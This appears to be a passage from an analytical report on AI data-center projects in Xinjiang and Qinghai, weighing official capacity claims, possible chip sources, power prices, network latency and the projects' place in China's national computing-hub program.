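The projects had their best chance to obtain H100s and H200s between their approval in late 2024 and the reported instruction a year later, when the grey market was the only source. If they had obtained 5% to 10% of the roughly 280,000 grey-market chips that Epoch AI's median estimates imply for 2024 and 2025, they would have had 14,000 to 28,000 by the end of 2025. This share is an assumption, and a generous one for a remote region competing with the country's leading AI companies. A few thousand chips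 spread over several operators would fit the known order sizes better. Obtaining 115,000 in that time would have required a buyer with tens of billions of yuan and priority access to much of the national supply.

Licensed chips came too late to help the projects in 2025, and few had reached the mainland by November 2026. Even if every H200 delivered to the big internet companies had gone to Xinjiang, the projects would still have fallen well short of their target.

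Operators could also have changed their plans and bought weaker chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the US rules. Operators could fill the data centers with such cards, or with Chinese chips, and use them to run trained AI models, though they are less suited to training large ones.

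The only known stock that could fill the original plans quickly is in Hong Kong. It consists of 600,000 H200s, about five times the 115,000 chips the plans call for, but as of early November Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, even for the companies it favored most.

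## What has been built, and how Xinjiang was tied to the program

Xinjiang has working AI data centers, regardless of which chips their operators obtained. Almost everything known about their size comes from local governments, state media and the companies involved, all of which promote the projects to investors and tenants. They therefore have reason to announce capacity early and not to disclose idle machines. Their figures are most informative where they conflict or fall short of an earlier forecast.

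### The Yiwu zone

The Yiwu zone occupies about 93 hectares of desert. Its first computing center opened in April 2024, and the main one, the 35,000-square-meter Tianshan Smart Valley (天山智谷), was ready that November, according to the article *戈壁荒滩上的“AI粮仓”* (2026) in the magazine 中国发展改革. That building, the largest, has room for more than 60,000 petaflops and was finished in the same quarter that local governments approved the 39 projects.

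Filling it took longer. Yu (于, 2026) reported in Xinjiang Daily that at the end of January 2026 the zone had 7,500 petaflops in use and was connecting another 14,500. In April, *以绿电驱动算力 以算力消纳绿电* (赵, 黄 and 姚, 2026), published in Guangming Daily, put the capacity in operation at 21,000 petaflops. That is close to the sum of the two January figures, so operators had probably switched on equipment that was already there.

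Growth then nearly stopped. On November 30, 华龙网's *三张“金名片” 渝疆协作“新支点”* (2026), published on the Chongqing government's news site, put the figure at 21,500 petaflops. In July, 中国发展改革 had expected more than 40,000 by the end of the year.

The 80,500 H100s and H200s that Tom's Hardware assigned to Yiwu would supply about 80,500 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or 161,000 in 8-bit. The 21,000 petaflops reported in April are 26% of the 16-bit total and 13% of the 8-bit total. Even the full 60,000 petaflops would fall short of both. Either the official plan leaves out some of the projects that Bloomberg counted, or companies registered more chips than planners expected the zone to hold.

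A data center of the size planned for Yiwu exists inside one of the hubs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and a model of cooling equipment to estimate that this Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The site runs on Huawei chips, its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, and it cost about $6.4 billion.

Recorded spending in Yiwu is far lower. The county's statistical bulletin, *伊吾县2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), shows that six electronic information projects received 1.17 billion yuan (about $165 million) from investors in 2025. Nyocor's subsidiary had assets of about 255,000 yuan per petaflop. At that rate, 21,500 petaflops would cost about 5.5 billion yuan. The bulletin does not support the idea that tens of thousands of H100s arrived in 2025, but it does not disprove the capacity figures either, because some of the spending fell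 in 2024 or 2026, and companies may lease servers or book them elsewhere.

Two other figures are hard to reconcile with these. Press reports in July 2025 cited 24,000 petaflops for the Xinjiang build-out. Zhao and Zhu wrote that Xinjiang-to-Chongqing computing, in which Xinjiang data centers serve users in Chongqing, passed 10,000 petaflops in December 2025, but the zone had only 7,500 in use a month later. The July figure may have included equipment that companies had ordered but not installed, since it is close to the 22,000 petaflops that the zone had running or half-connected in January. It could also be an 8-bit figure, equal to 12,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision. The December figure must include idle equipment or sites outside the zone, unless one of the reports is wrong.

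### Which chips, and who uses them

Officials describe only one batch of the zone's chips in any detail. In June 2025 the scheme switched on this batch, which has 2,048 Chinese chips in 128 servers, according to 华龙网. Even if these were Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would supply only about 1,600 petaflops, so the source of most of the zone's computing power is unidentified.

中国发展改革 describes the project that includes these 2,048 chips as Xinjiang's first sizable cluster of domestic chips for industry. Yet Envicool reported 7,000 petaflops running in Yiwu within weeks of the launch of those chips. If both statements are right, most of the zone's early capacity ran on foreign chips.

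The computing power per rack suggests that the chips were powerful. Envicool's figure of 7,000 petaflops in 250 racks works out to 28 petaflops a rack. In 16-bit arithmetic, that would take 28 H100s (three or four servers) or nearly 190 of the weaker H20s, and no ordinary rack could hold that many H20s. The H800 would also fit, and companies in China could buy it legally until October 2023. Huawei's densest systems come close too, if the "first sizable cluster" claim is loose, as such claims in promotional articles often are. The density is the best indication in the official record that Yiwu had chips of the H100's class, but it is calculated from two publicity figures and does not show which model they were.

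New capacity is more likely to use Chinese hardware. 华龙网 describes the planned China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud center as a domestic computing center in the 10,000-petaflop class, with Alibaba Cloud supplying the servers. Progress has been slow. The partners held a foundation ceremony in December 2025 and a construction ceremony on September 9, 2026, and the winning bidder was announced only after the October holiday.

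Demand is harder to measure than capacity. Yan reported that the carmaker Changan began using computing power from Hami on September 9 to develop its driver-assistance model, and that one of its executives expected development cycles to shorten by 30%. Yan also quotes a September report by Chongqing's communications regulator, which describes 340 petaflops in use in one Xinjiang cluster serving Chongqing's universities, research institutes and companies. That is 3.4% of the 10,000 petaflops claimed for the scheme, though other clusters may also serve Chongqing.

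In Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026), a local official, Paruq Yehya, said that three clients were competing for one company's computing power. But he also said machines were "waiting for" people, because the equipment had arrived before staff with the technical, operating and marketing skills to run it. This admission deserves more weight than the usual claims of strong demand because it doesn't help promote the zone.

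The official reports on the zone give no utilization rate. An operator in Urumqi claims more than 90%, but that figure covers a pool of over 5,000 petaflops, of which 1,021 are its own and the rest come from elsewhere. In June 2026, the credit rating agency Dagong (大公国际) found that low utilization was a long-standing problem nationally, with some kinds of computing power in short supply and others idle.

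### Power prices and network delay

Wu (吴, 2026) reported in *戈壁滩上“长出”算电协同样本* that electricity in the Yiwu zone costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Chongqing's regulator gives the same price for Yiwu and compares it with 0.7 to 0.8 yuan in Chongqing. Yiwu's average temperature of about 4°C also helps keep costs down, and the zone says that cooling and other overheads add less than 18% to the power its computers draw.

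Officials also advertise prices of 0.30 or 0.31 yuan from wind and solar farms with dedicated lines to the data centers. For Yiwu this is a forecast, since as of July construction of the lines was due to run from September 2026 to May 2027. That timetable casts doubt on a zone employee's statement to Wu in October that direct lines already gave the zone 100% green power. Thermal power stations generated 79% of the electricity produced in Yiwu County in 2025, according to the county bulletin.

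The value of the discount depends on how much electricity the computing uses. 中国发展改革 assumes that 10,000 petaflops use about 35 gigawatt-hours a year at full load, which looks too low for H100s. Providing 10,000 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic would take 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, which would use nearly 130 gigawatt-hours a year including cooling. The magazine's own figures for a gigawatt-scale site agree with this higher estimate, since they imply about four times as much power per petaflop as its 10,000-petaflop example.

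At a price difference of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the 10,000 H100s would cost about 52 million yuan less a year. That is around 2% of the cost of the servers, which would have been about 2.5 billion yuan at late-2025 grey-market prices. The saving is worthwhile, but an operator could easily lose more by leaving chips idle while it looks for staff. Dagong cites an estimate that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs, which is consistent with the small saving because operating costs exclude the purchase of the chips.

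Reports of the network delay between Hami and Chongqing differ by a factor of three. In May 2026, Xinhua reported a delay of about 50 milliseconds, too slow for real-time uses such as autonomous driving, which it said require 30 milliseconds or less. 华龙网 reported a one-way delay of 16.2 milliseconds, measured in October 2025 over a 3,100-kilometer route.

Light takes about 15.5 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fiber, so 16.2 milliseconds is plausible for a dedicated line and could hardly be reduced. A round trip would take at least 32 milliseconds. Xinhua's figure may be for a round trip over an ordinary connection, with extra delays. Neither delay matters much for training.

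### Other sites in Xinjiang

Other parts of Xinjiang also report large capacities. The figures in this table come from Yu, 华龙网 and Shi's *算力起势* (石, 2026), written for Xinjiang Daily.

| Site | Petaflops reported | Petaflops planned |
|---|---|---|
| Yiwu zone, Hami | 21,500 in operation (November 2026) | 60,000 |
| Karamay | More than 20,000 (end of 2025) | Not given |
| Toli County, Tacheng | 12,500 running (early 2026) | 75,000 registered |
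| China Unicom site, Changji | Under construction (June 2026) | 16,000, due in November 2026 |
| Anhui-Xinjiang AI park, Urumqi | 1,021 in operation (June 2026) | Not given |

Xinjiang had just under 30,000 petaflops of AI computing at the end of June 2026, according to 热米娜 (2026), in *数字丝路 乘“数”而上*, an article in the national statistics bureau's newspaper. The local figures add up to about 55,000, or more than 42,000 without Toli, which is not in any of the four clusters the article lists. The regional total is safer to use because Karamay's total may include non-AI computing, and some places may count machines that are not running or use 8-bit figures. Shi reported that Xinjiang was aiming for 60,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the June total in six months.

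Xinjiang had little more than 1% of China's AI computing. The national total was 2.45 million petaflops at the end of July, with more than 80% of it in the eight hubs, according to National Data Administration figures quoted in *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026). Inner Mongolia alone had 326,000 petaflops, and Gansu's Qingyang cluster had passed 100,000 by the end of 2025, according to *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026).

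### Qinghai

Much less is documented about Qinghai. Its largest known AI project is Turing Town (图灵小镇), which was to reach 20,000 petaflops in 2026. Lin's (林) *从绿电到“绿算”,从算力到“算利”* calls it the biggest green computing investment the province has attracted. The article relies heavily on executives of H3C, an equipment maker involved in the project, and doesn't name the chips. There is no public confirmation that the site reached its target.

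Qinghai's better-documented data centers belong to state telecom companies and are older than the AI plans. China Telecom opened one in 2022 with a budget of 1 billion yuan and room for 9,000 standard racks, its cloud business announced in *全国首个零碳绿色大数据中心开园* (2022). That capacity is three times Gansu's threshold for a large data center. The site is also on an official list of green data centers, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2023年度国家绿色数据中心名单*, alongside China Unicom and China Mobile sites in the province. China Telecom advertised hosting, storage and backup, and the rack count does not show whether the site has AI chips.

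Qinghai has experimented with matching computing to its power supply. By 2024, a control center in Xining, the provincial capital, was tracking power generation and data center consumption together (Zhong, Du and Zhang, 2024, *Qinghai's Smart Computing Powered by Green Energy*). In July 2026, the provincial grid company tested moving computing work between Qinghai University and a national supercomputing center in Wuxi, near Shanghai, based on differences in electricity prices (Sxcoal, *Qinghai power grid completes cross-province computing dispatch test*). None of these sources mentions H100s or H200s, and nothing connects a particular Qinghai site to the 39 approvals.

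### Xinjiang-to-Chongqing computing

Xinjiang's strongest formal link to the program is a joint data center scheme with Chongqing, which belongs to the Chengdu-Chongqing hub. A Chongqing delegation proposed the scheme during a visit to Yiwu in June 2024. That August, the National Data Administration gave Xinjiang and Chongqing a written task order for it, with five tasks for Hami, a Yiwu official told 华龙网. Xinjiang would supply energy and Chongqing customers, while China Mobile would build the data center and Alibaba Cloud would provide domestic servers. The two governments and two companies signed an agreement in April 2025.

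The task order came before the 39 approvals, and only eight months after the same agency helped issue the 2023 opinion steering new computing power toward the hubs. A central agency had therefore already endorsed Yiwu county as a place to build when companies registered their projects there. The order specified domestic servers, so the endorsement did not extend to the companies' chips.

Chongqing now treats this capacity as part of its own supply. In June 2026 the city government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* called for clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base, and for a jointly built backbone network with two separate routes. It set a target of 100,000 petaflops of AI computing that Chongqing can schedule by 2027, up from 30,000 in 2025. An earlier draft, 重庆市大数据发展局's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, set the target at 110,000.

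Chongqing's scheduling platform connects 25 data centers in ten provinces and cities. Its "schedulable" capacity therefore need not be in Chongqing or in use by the city's companies, and the city's total may include machines that Xinjiang also counts.

### The computing and electricity pilot

Shi wrote in June 2026 that Xinjiang's status as a national pilot for computing and electricity gives it the same policies as the eight hubs. If so, the main disadvantages of building in Xinjiang, such as weaker access to energy quotas and limits on tax breaks, may have disappeared. But Shi cites no central document, and no published central text is known to confirm the claim, so it is best read as the region's account of its status.

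The central government has encouraged the coordination of computing and electricity. Its 2026 work report was the first to mention the idea, and in May four agencies issued the National Development and Reform Commission's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). They addressed it to authorities in every province, so it is not evidence that Xinjiang has special status. *EconoScope* (2026), from the state news service ECNS, calls the region only "one of" the country's pilots.

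Xinjiang still lacks at least one thing the 2021 plan promised the hubs: a direct connection to the national internet backbone. In August 2026 Zhang Yingchun, the region's executive vice chairman, said it was seeking faster construction of one, as Chen (陈, 2026) reported in *新疆维吾尔自治区答新京报贝壳财经*. Pilot status may bring benefits similar to those of a hub, but it has not made Xinjiang a ninth hub.

### Why the projects are outside the hubs

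Local defiance of central planning is a more plausible explanation for the building in Toli County than in Yiwu County. Yiwu set out to attract data centers in 2022, soon after the central agencies had told local governments to keep large ones inside the hub clusters. Hami made this a city strategy in 2023, and national backing followed only in 2024. But defiance is hard to reconcile with the task order or with China Mobile, a centrally owned company, building in Yiwu. In Toli, companies had registered six times as much capacity by early 2026 as they had running, and Yu mentions no central order behind it.

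Cheap power gives investors a reason to build in the west and Beijing a reason to allow it. China used 94.3% of its available wind power and 94.8% of its available solar power in 2025, both down from the year before, according to Dagong. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), an outside assessment, concludes that the government appears to want data centers to absorb surplus renewable power. That supports building in Xinjiang, but the hubs in Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia also have plenty of wind and sun. The power price gap between Xinjiang and those hubs matters more in explaining why a company chose Xinjiang over them than the gap with Chongqing, which officials advertise. Local offers, such as the right to build wind and solar farms, may have mattered more than either price gap.

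The evidence from Yiwu best fits a gradual official extension of the program. Central officials said in 2023 that they might widen the hubs, but they instead gave Yiwu, a county outside them, the job of supplying a city inside one. Huanqiu (环球网) reported in 2026 that the eight hubs can reach one another within 20 milliseconds, and the Hami-Chongqing line meets that standard too. 热米娜 describes Xinjiang as a key point in the program's westward extension, but is writing to promote the region, and the task order covers only one scheme. Local ambition and cheap power remain the better-supported explanations for Karamay, Toli and most other sites.

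Qinghai has its own national status as the first pilot province for coordinating green power and computing, according to a broadcast reproduced in Seetao's *Green power and computing power are heading towards each other* (2026). This is some evidence that the program was officially extended there too, and cheap renewable power is a plausible reason to build there. But there is no known equivalent of the Chongqing task order, and no official claim that Qinghai receives the same policies as the hubs. Too little is known about who approved Qinghai's share of the 39 projects, or where they are, to test the case for local defiance there either.
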